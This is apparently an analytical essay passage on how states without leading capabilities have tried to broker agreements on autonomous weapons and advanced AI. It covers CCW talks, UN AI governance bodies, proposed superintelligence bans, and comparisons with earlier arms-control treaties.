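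Governments that support two tiers disagree about what belongs in the first. Germany, which promotes the approach together with France, would prohibit fully autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not direct, so this prohibition might affect very little that armies plan to buy. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that directly target people, including weapons that armies want.

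The regulations depend on how much control a person must have over the weapon. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Richard Moyes, one of its founders, had earlier questioned Norwegian officials about the failure rate of their cluster munitions. Supporters of this standard argue that a person must understand what the weapon is likely to attack and be able to intervene, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the attack is lawful or take responsibility for it.

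The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Under this standard, a commander could exercise judgment by launching a well-tested weapon under suitable conditions, even if no one could call it back. American officials argue that closer control is sometimes worse, for example when a person would react too slowly to an incoming missile. This argument works well for missile defence but less well for attacks on people, where there is often more time and the risk of a mistake is greater.

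By 2025 the rolling text combined the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the combined phrase meant. Like "control" in the Irish resolution of 1961, the wording may be acceptable to everyone only because each government can interpret it differently.

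Some of the most controversial military uses of AI also fall outside the definition. The Israeli army has used AI in Gaza to help select targets for people to approve. If an officer makes the final choice, the weapon is not autonomous, even if the officer spends only seconds checking the recommendation.

### The positions of the military powers

The five main military powers in these talks agree on less than their resistance to a treaty suggests.

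| State | Vote in committee, 2023 | Vote in committee, October 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Voluntary rules; no treaty |
| Russia | Against | Against | Existing law is enough; talks belong in the CCW |
| China | Abstained | Not among the opponents | A ban on using a narrowly defined group of weapons |
| India | Against | Not among the opponents | A treaty is premature; talks belong in the CCW |
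| Israel | Abstained | Against | Existing law is enough; no treaty |

The United States could support the first resolution because it asked only for a report. Human Rights Watch says that American opposition was the main reason the 2024 text did not open treaty negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that only the United States, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution of October 2026. By then the text called for negotiations and Donald Trump had returned to office, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change in the American vote.

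China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways people do not expect. A weapon would apparently need all five features to fall under the ban. China could accept such a rule without giving up much, and could still build the weapons.

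India opposed the 2023 resolution partly because it did not want a second forum alongside the CCW. It was not listed among the opponents in 2026, which may mean that it has become more flexible, but this is weak evidence about whether it would join a treaty. China and India also avoided voting against the nuclear ban conference in 2016, and neither has signed the treaty that followed.

### The text of September 2026 and the Review Conference

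On 5 September 2026 the expert group agreed on its elements. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, as saying that 128 states, the full membership of the CCW, had reached consensus. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the text defined the weapons and was a first step towards possible treaty talks.

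Governments could agree partly because the elements did not bind them. Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to the record of the closing session in UN Transcripts. It also stated how it understood the passages that say what states "must" do. The elements left out some rules that campaigners considered essential. HeadTopics lists predictability, reliability and traceability, which would let investigators reconstruct how a weapon chose its target.

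The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules that would keep people in control of the weapons. Four of the seven had been in the core group that ran the cluster munitions talks. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

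The talks continued through the last night and ended on the morning of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the proceedings and that the United States did not support binding rules either, although more than 100 states wanted a treaty. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and his Peruvian colleague Elmer Schialer Salcedo negotiated a compromise under which the expert group will spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument, instead of the five the United States had asked for.

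Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

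The new mandate is a little stronger than the old one, since the experts may now write the instrument itself and not just a list of elements. But Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Governments will not decide until 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, and any one of them will still be able to block that.

### Why a standalone process has not begun

No standalone treaty process on autonomous weapons has begun. Austria had at least as much diplomatic support in November 2026 as Norway had in 2006, but it did not announce its own conference. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots had already urged governments to negotiate with whichever states were willing.

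The CCW has no mandate for a treaty because of its consensus rule, yet the majority has stayed there even though the General Assembly could call a negotiating conference by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. October's resolution had the support of 163 states, 40 more than approved the nuclear ban conference in committee. However, some of the 163 would probably hesitate to negotiate without the main military powers. Germany, for instance, told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus in the CCW, though it did not rule out supporting a different kind of mandate.

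The compromise also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. The CCW talks on cluster munitions offered a similar alternative after 2006, but by then Norway had already set a deadline for its own treaty. Austria would now have to persuade states to leave a process in which they have just been promised a text.

A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would achieve less at first than the mine and cluster munition bans did, because few states yet have large numbers of weapons that find and attack people or vehicles on their own. It would work mainly by discouraging states from acquiring them. That could still be worthwhile, because a weapon is easier to give up before an army depends on it. Military planners who expect to face such weapons in a war may instead conclude that their own armies need them.

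### Whether the brokers needed military AI of their own

Even if Austria had possessed advanced military AI, the outcome of November 2026 would probably have been the same. The main disputes were about whether the rules should be binding and how long the experts should work, and neither could be settled with technical knowledge. The experts had already agreed on a definition under a Dutch chair, although the Netherlands is not among the leading developers. Russia also used the consensus rule to stop the conference from reviewing existing protocols on mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, which are much older technologies. This makes it hard to accept Russia's earlier complaint that Austria was the one undermining the CCW.

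Not having such weapons may have been a greater disadvantage to the brokers when they negotiated the text. To say how predictable a weapon must be, they need to know how its performance in tests compares with its performance in combat, and the armies and companies that develop it hold most of that information. Norway could test its own M85 bomblets, but none of the states leading the current effort has published a comparable study of an autonomous weapon. Without one, they have difficulty answering the claim that greater accuracy will spare civilians. Austria's own 2025 resolution accepts that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

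Better evidence alone would not have been enough, however. Army tests of the M85 did not persuade Britain to give up the weapon. It did so only when other states were ready to finish a treaty without Britain. The states seeking rules on autonomous weapons have no comparable study and no negotiation that can go ahead without the military powers. They could start such a negotiation without building any weapons.

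Ukraine may be the best-placed supporter to provide the evidence. It has used drones with some autonomous guidance against Russian forces, and LB.ua lists it among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. But Ukraine is in a harder position than Norway was in 2006. It is fighting Russia, which opposes binding rules, and it has already suspended the mine ban because Russia is not bound by it.

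## Efforts by states without leading laboratories to broker agreements on advanced AI

While Austria was pressing the UN General Assembly for rules on autonomous weapons, Costa Rica and Spain were negotiating a resolution there on civilian AI. Neither Costa Rica nor Spain has a frontier laboratory, an organisation that develops AI models at or near the highest current capability. Nearly all frontier laboratories are American or Chinese. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

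Any limit on advanced AI would therefore fall mainly on these two possessor states. Other states have so far brokered a scientific panel, a forum for discussion and a human rights treaty, none of which restricts what a laboratory may build. Some campaigners want middle powers to start a much stronger treaty without waiting for the United States or China.

### What Costa Rica and Spain negotiated

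In September 2024, UN members decided in the Global Digital Compact to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left open who would sit on the panel and what the Dialogue could decide. That November, the General Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the talks as co-facilitators. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025) dates their first meeting to 17 January 2025.

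Co-facilitators write the drafts but cannot impose one. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández issued a first full text in March and four revisions by July. They told delegations in a letter of 4 June that the second revision combined governments' edits with "bridging proposals" on disputed points (United Nations, 2025).

The most disputed point was whether the Dialogue should lead to a further agreement. The third revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for another pair of co-facilitators to prepare a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Later versions weakened this provision twice.

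| Text (2025) | What would follow the Dialogue's sessions |
|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | No further agreement |
| Third revision, 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration that governments would negotiate for that review |
| Resolution as adopted, 26 August | Consultations on "common understandings", as material for that review |

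CADE, a civil-society alliance on digital policy, says in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) that the planned resolution was contentious, but does not name the governments that objected. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning that it would be treated as agreed unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a weaker version more than five weeks later, so at least one government probably objected. The final text still went slightly further than the early June draft.

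The co-facilitators made other concessions. From the third revision on, the text covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). This kept the dispute over autonomous weapons out of the talks, but military and non-military uses of advanced AI are hard to separate, since a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can also find them in an army's. The new bodies also received no budget of their own and depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes.

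Governments also argued over who would choose the experts. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the March text had the Secretary-General appoint a committee of twenty. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that Iran wanted the choice to stay "firmly under the authority of Member States". Under the compromise, the Secretary-General recommends forty people after an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Rahimi-Midani worries that this limit will exclude some of the best experts, but it also prevents Americans and Chinese from holding more than four of the forty seats between them.

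He also complains about access. In eight months of talks, the co-facilitators invited companies, academics and campaigners only twice, for a couple of hours each time. Their access matters more for AI than it did for mines, because private companies own most of the technology and know the most about it.

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was evidently willing to oppose a text alone, which suggests that it let the AI resolution pass without a vote because it could accept the result.

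Spain's Foreign Ministry calls the two ambassadors' leadership key to the consensus. The claim is only partly convincing by Moravcsik's test. Governments had agreed to create both bodies before Costa Rica and Spain took over, and Yang could have appointed another pair. But the two ambassadors kept the panel fairly independent, and they found wording for the next step when they could have dropped it. They mediated competently but did less than Ireland did in 1958, when it proposed an exchange that no other government had put to the Assembly.

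### The Geneva session of July 2026

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

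The panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because, in their view, these would politicise the panel's evidence. That is a reasonable way to protect a new scientific body, although it allows governments to accept the findings without acting on them.

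The meeting produced no binding text. Its main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing initiatives on AI governance without creating a regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" as a first target for 2027, meaning that countries would use the same terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. Chatham House thinks such technical measures are possible even while the great powers are at odds, but says the approach cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

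The preparations for Geneva showed how hard it would be to get more from this forum. In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. Most governments in Geneva wanted more AI, unlike the governments that supported the mine ban, few of which wanted more mines. A broker that wants limits on AI therefore has to persuade its natural supporters before it can put pressure on the states that have the technology.

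The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs are to hold the consultations on common understandings. The Assembly has not authorised any later session, but could do so at the 2027 review.

Costa Rica and El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, at a summit in late June, less than two weeks before the Geneva session. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which said that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, but its wording could cover other groups too. Reuters could not establish whether the department ever sent it.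 A small state that wants to mediate on AI may have to consider whether it would lose access to American technology by doing so.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council's members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Costa Rica, but not China. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, chaired the talks.

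The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", an option that made the text easier for the United States to accept. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, the stage at which a laboratory trains a new model.

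The Council of Europe's convention on AI enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day, but nobody ratified it in its first year. A Swiss chairman and a mostly European group of negotiators got the United States to sign an AI treaty, but it requires very little of American laboratories.

### The talks between the United States and China

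The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

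No third state is known to have helped arrange the dialogue. The two governments had little need of one, since they had embassies in each other's capitals and a summit already scheduled. The superpowers also settled the central articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in private, but by then they had an Irish resolution to start from and an eighteen-nation committee waiting for a draft. The new dialogue has no agreed text to build on, and the two countries do not have to satisfy a wider group of states. So far they have committed only to talk, but a third state might still be useful if they tried to reach an agreement that each would have to verify.

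### A treaty designed to start without the superpowers

The most detailed plan for a middle-power treaty comes from Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaigning organisation. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and cannot stop the superpowers on their own. By default, they would make what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. Even if that superpower won, they would lose everything if it could not control its own system. A coalition of middle powers is meant to give them another choice.

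Under the plan, which does not name founding members, the agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, no member has to impose penalties on a superpower or bear the cost of doing so.

The population condition is the harder of the two to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30% of world output but have about 9% of the world's people. They would need India to join, or about four countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. Many governments outside the rich world went to Geneva asking for more access to AI, and joining this treaty would mean cutting themselves off from the main suppliers.

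Members would also accept limits at home, under a separate system of verification. The plan points to one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above a threshold such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which could make the limits on computing power useless. The upper threshold is well below the scale of today's leading models, so it would probably also stop companies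 such as France's Mistral from training new large models.

Pressure on states outside the coalition would increase in stages:

1. From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a state carried on with dangerous research outside the verification system, members would tighten the export controls and impose targeted sanctions.
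3. Further violations would bring broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would specify in advance how members would respond to the crossing of each red line, and all members would act together. A superpower would then know what to expect and could not easily single out one country for retaliation.

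Economic pressure is also supposed to bring in the superpowers. As the coalition grows, staying outside it costs more. At some point, one superpower could badly damage its rival by joining the coalition and adding to the sanctions. Each would then have a reason to join first, because the one left outside would face sanctions from the rest of the world.

The last step on the ladder, attacking a data centre, has a legal problem. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. A promise among the coalition's members not to condemn each other for such an attack would therefore not make it lawful against the United States or China.

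Critics have focused on whether the members would stay together. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the paper for admitting what it would take to stop the superpowers. But he calls it an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps" and large rewards for any member that defects. The United States could deal with members separately, offering one government an exemption from tariffs and threatening to stop sharing intelligence with another.

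The plan concedes that its first version did not deal with this. It suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, and says that the coalition ultimately depends on leaders who truly believe in the danger. A government that expects even a successful American ASI to leave its own state powerless would be hard to buy off. But this answer shifts the difficulty to forming the coalition. Heavy penalties would discourage hesitant governments from joining, and if enough leaders already held such beliefs, the coalition would be much easier to form.

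The plan's other weakness is timing, because a superpower that thought ASI was a few years away might accept almost any economic loss to get there first. The drafters agree, and say this is why the plan includes measures beyond sanctions. They hope economic pressure would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers strengthened their military deterrent. However, according to the companion paper, if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea withheld chips or equipment, they could delay a superpower only for the few years it would need to build its own supply chain.

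### Treaties that begin in Washington or Beijing

Scher and colleagues also support a ban on ASI, but they want the United States and China to lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. They argue that if only cautious countries stop, the rest will carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other states would join later, for security and access to permitted AI or under threat of sanctions. A few with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats on the council. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate, since its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

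This plan has far more leverage than the middle-power treaty, because the states applying the limits would control most of the computing power. MIRI argues that such a coalition could work without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The strongest objection is that neither superpower wants the agreement. Scher and his colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet, but reply that governments may change their minds quickly and will then need a ready text. They have therefore drafted one, with stages for putting it into effect.

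ControlAI now also addresses Washington. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, by its founder, Miotti (2026), calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement with other countries. Members of the agreement would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to develop superintelligence. Miotti does not mention a right of self-defence or a coalition that starts without the United States.

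Miotti answers doubts about feasibility by writing that people also called nuclear non-proliferation impossible, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than he needs because by the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own. A ban on ASI would require them to give up something that each still hopes to have first. His better argument is that no government has an interest in a system that could overpower its own security forces, but this persuades only leaders who believe that such a system is both possible and uncontrollable.

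### The calls for Canada to lead

In June 2026, officials and researchers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio oversees. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that several speakers wanted middle powers to set limits for AI companies separately from the United States and China, possibly under Canadian leadership. Most speakers were anonymous under the meeting's rules, which makes it hard to judge how much support they had. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also says that middle powers, including Canada, must now build a framework for AI safety.

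The speakers in Ottawa drew on a speech Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had given in Davos earlier in the year, urging middle powers to work together against greater ones. One policy adviser said the speech had led to little, and admitted that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the bargaining power. The adviser proposed building the coalition first and making demands later.

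Another speaker suggested that employees of the leading laboratories could be a less usual source of leverage. On a recent trip to California, the speaker had met employees who were very worried about the pace of development, did not trust the American government to act in good faith, and wanted middle powers to step in. They could give a broker technical information that it cannot get elsewhere. But this account is second-hand, and employees do not decide what their companies build.

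The comparison with Canada's work on landmines is discouraging. In October 1996, Lloyd Axworthy met with dozens of governments that already supported a ban and gave them a date to sign it. The Ottawa meeting of 2026 had no draft, deadline or list of countries. That same week, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

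### The case for more modest aims

Leicht thinks that trying to steer American laboratories from abroad is a mistake. He points to the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt so far, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He expects the companies to enlist the American government against any of its rules that becomes a real burden. He also argues that such campaigns do harm, because they let opponents in the United States portray AI safety as a foreign import and reduce campaigners' influence at home by asking governments to use scarce political capital on the world's behalf.

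Leicht proposes that middle powers prepare for advanced AI instead of trying to prevent it. They could defend themselves against cyberattacks and other misuse, protect their economies, and keep regional conflicts from flaring up as the technology spreads unevenly. This plan relies mostly on their leverage over their own institutions. An obvious objection is that good defences at home are little help if a laboratory abroad loses control of an ASI. Leicht replies that attempts to influence development fail anyway, so the money and talent do more good elsewhere, and that countries which first become stronger might later gain real influence. He is probably right that no middle power can dictate terms to the United States today. He says less about whether one could help draft or mediate terms that the United States had its own reasons to want, as Mexico did in 1967.

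Brookings also recommends a modest aim, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would build enough capacity of their own in selected areas, such as industrial robots and the software that runs hospitals or power grids, to avoid depending completely on either superpower. They could create a market for these products by agreeing to buy from one another.

Brookings, like Conjecture and ControlAI, sees leverage in the chip-printing machines, optics, materials and memory chips that American companies need from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But it advises against using these as "instruments of pressure", because threats would provoke the confrontation that the strategy is supposed to avoid. Even without threats, it expects some American retaliation, such as new licence conditions on chips, and proposes stockpiles and a wider range of suppliers in response. The United States had already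 acted quickly to restrict foreign access in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

The strongest objection to the Brookings plan is that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Brookings acknowledges the gap but says Europe could afford to borrow the money if its governments agreed. Even a flagship project such as Japan's Noetra, which develops AI for robots, plans to run on about 27,500 American chips.

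Forethought, a research group, argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, and that the allies should bargain with that help while they can. The United Arab Emirates has already made such a deal. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), it used its capital and energy to gain access to advanced American models, and gave up its hopes of full independence in return. A bargain like this can get a country better terms, but it is a poor basis for limiting AI because it helps the United States develop the technology faster.

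In a separate analysis, Chatham House concludes that binding cooperation is nearly impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Middle powers have lost much of their interest in strict rules because they worry about their own access to the technology. Chatham House expects serious governance only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating.

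On this view, brokers would gain leverage from an event they don't control. Supporters of a ban would object that the first real crisis with an ASI could also be the last. Smaller accidents may come earlier, and Scher and his colleagues wrote their draft for such an accident. Britain could also be useful after one. Chatham House recommends Britain as a broker on shared technical standards because the country has strong AI safety research and can talk to both Washington and Beijing.

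## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The efforts on advanced AI are too recent to judge by their results, but the table compares the older ones.

| Broker and effort | Place on the scale | Tasks | Forum and decision rule | Main possessors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, resolutions of 1958–1961 | No capability | Agenda-setting, first drafts | General Assembly; votes, then acclamation | Let the final text pass | A recommendation that became the basis for the NPT |
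| Mexico, NPT | No capability | Drafting, mediating | ENDC, where the superpowers controlled the draft; vote in the Assembly | United States, Soviet Union and Britain joined at the start, France and China in 1992 | In force since 1970; India, Pakistan and Israel outside |
| Sweden, NPT | Able to build, abstaining | Drafting, technical advice | As for Mexico | As for Mexico | As for Mexico |
| Canada, landmines | Minor possessor, former producer | Convening, setting a deadline | Standalone process; two-thirds majority | Britain, France and Italy joined; United States, Russia and China did not | In force since 1999; 162 parties |
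| Norway, cluster munitions | Minor possessor | Agenda-setting, convening, drafting, testing | Standalone process; no veto | Britain, France and Germany joined; United States, Russia, China and Israel did not | In force since 2010; 112 parties |
| Austria, Mexico, Costa Rica and others, nuclear ban | No capability | All four tasks | Conference under General Assembly rules; majority vote | None joined | In force since 2021; 75 parties |
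| Austria, autonomous weapons | Depends on the definition | Agenda-setting, convening | CCW; consensus, with supporting votes in the Assembly | Take part, but some block a treaty mandate | No treaty |

The three common explanations for success are the broker's own qualities, its choice of forum and rules, and the interests the possessors already had. There are too few cases for statistics, but some useful comparisons are possible because several countries worked on more than one treaty and states negotiated on two of the weapons in more than one forum.

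### The same brokers with different results

Norway's record suggests that a broker's skill or reputation does not decide the outcome, because its results varied. In 1974 Norway and six other states proposed a ban that would have covered cluster munitions, but the proposal failed. In 2006 Norway started a process that produced a treaty. In 2013 it hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, then dropped out before the treaty talks.

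Austria's record varies even more. It drafted the mine ban, belonged to the core group on cluster munitions and helped lead the nuclear ban. But twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have not led to a treaty mandate, even though Austrian diplomats had more experience by then.

A broker's place on the scale of possession seems to explain more. Canada and Norway, both minor possessors, led treaties that Britain and France joined, while the states without nuclear weapons that led the nuclear ban attracted no nuclear powers. But the Canadian and Norwegian treaties covered weapons that mattered much less to their owners than nuclear weapons do. No state has led a standalone ban on a conventional weapon that it did not possess at all, so it is impossible to tell how much the brokers' own stockpiles contributed. The NPT suggests that possession was not essential, since Ireland and Mexico,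 which could not have built a bomb, had more influence on its text than Sweden, which probably could have.

The broker's qualities affected when a treaty was concluded and what it contained. Lloyd Axworthy's deadline and Norway's tests of its own shells are the clearest examples. Canada and Norway also had to be willing to annoy the United States. That willingness depended more on the ministers in office than on any lasting national quality, and Norway lost it on nuclear weapons when its government changed.

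### Two weapons in two forums

Landmines and cluster munitions provide the best evidence that the forum matters. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW could agree only on tighter limits for mines, but sixteen months later states meeting in Oslo adopted a complete ban. Cluster munitions went from deadlock in the CCW to a treaty in eighteen months. The weapons and most of the governments were the same, although Britain and France had elected new governments shortly before the mine talks in Oslo.

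Leaving the CCW removed the veto and made stricter texts possible, but it did not bring in the states that had used the veto. The United States, Russia and China stayed outside both treaties. The conference that considered the seven-state proposal in 1974 could decide by vote, but the proposal failed because too few governments wanted the ban.

A standalone process may also succeed because of support that existed before it began. Governments usually invite others to negotiate only when they expect enough of them to come. Canada issued its invitation at a meeting of states that had just endorsed a ban. The comparison between forums therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, though those states could not have obtained a ban in the CCW, regardless of their number.

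The talks on autonomous weapons show that a majority does not always use the forum available to it. Many of the states that want negotiations seem to hesitate to start them without the main military powers, so the possessors' preferences also influence the choice of forum.

The NPT benefited from being negotiated in a forum that the nuclear-armed states dominated. Mexico and Sweden had to accept the superpowers' central articles, but the bargain depended on the superpowers, so a treaty adopted by outvoting them would have been useless.

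### Interests that governments had and interests that changed

The NPT is also the clearest case of the nuclear powers getting what they already wanted, which was to stop other countries from building the bomb. The nuclear ban fits the same explanation, since it offered them nothing they wanted and they all refused it.

This kind of explanation easily becomes circular, because if Britain gave up a weapon, one can always say that it must not have needed it. A fair test requires evidence of what the government wanted beforehand, and some exists for cluster munitions. Britain defended its M85 shells from 2005 until the last week of the negotiations. According to Nonproliferation eLearning, Australia, France and the Netherlands, all strong supporters of the mine ban, also resisted a comprehensive ban on cluster munitions until the end and wanted to prohibit only old models with high failure rates.

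According to the same teaching unit, governments thought cluster munitions more useful than mines, and the harm to civilians was smaller. If possessors' interests decided the matter, the cluster munitions treaty should have been much harder to get than the mine treaty. Yet these governments gave up all the munitions the treaty bans, including some they had bought recently. The unit's explanation is that they were "rhetorically entrapped" because they had publicly accepted the aim of protecting civilians and could no longer ask for an exemption without seeming to contradict themselves. Much of the ammunition was old, but the M85 was fairly modern and Britain had plainly hoped to keep it.

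Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, explains how governments can come to see their interests differently. He chose landmines as a hard case, because scholars had mostly studied campaigners' influence outside security policy, where governments might be expected to define their own interests. His analysis of the campaign describes several ways in which it changed their minds:

- Campaigners published information about the injuries, which turned an ordinary weapon into a political problem.
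- They built networks of supporters inside governments as well as outside them.
- They "grafted" the ban onto an older principle, that armies must not use weapons which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.
- They demanded that governments justify their mines in public, so that the burden of proof moved from the critics to the users.

The campaign against cluster munitions used the same methods. It presented its ban as an extension of the mine ban by arguing that unexploded submunitions were effectively landmines.

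On Price's account, Canada deserves less credit, because campaigners had changed the debate before Axworthy issued his invitation. The account also fits Britain and France better than the United States, where campaigners were just as active but the generals still got their way.

Borrie reached similar conclusions about cluster munitions after almost ninety interviews. He argues that theories that explain treaties by military and economic power, which would treat the convention as a minor exception, cannot explain why governments changed their preferences. Governments agreed on what counted as "unacceptable harm" only late in the negotiations, which suggests that many did not arrive with fixed positions. He also found that the campaigners' influence had limits.

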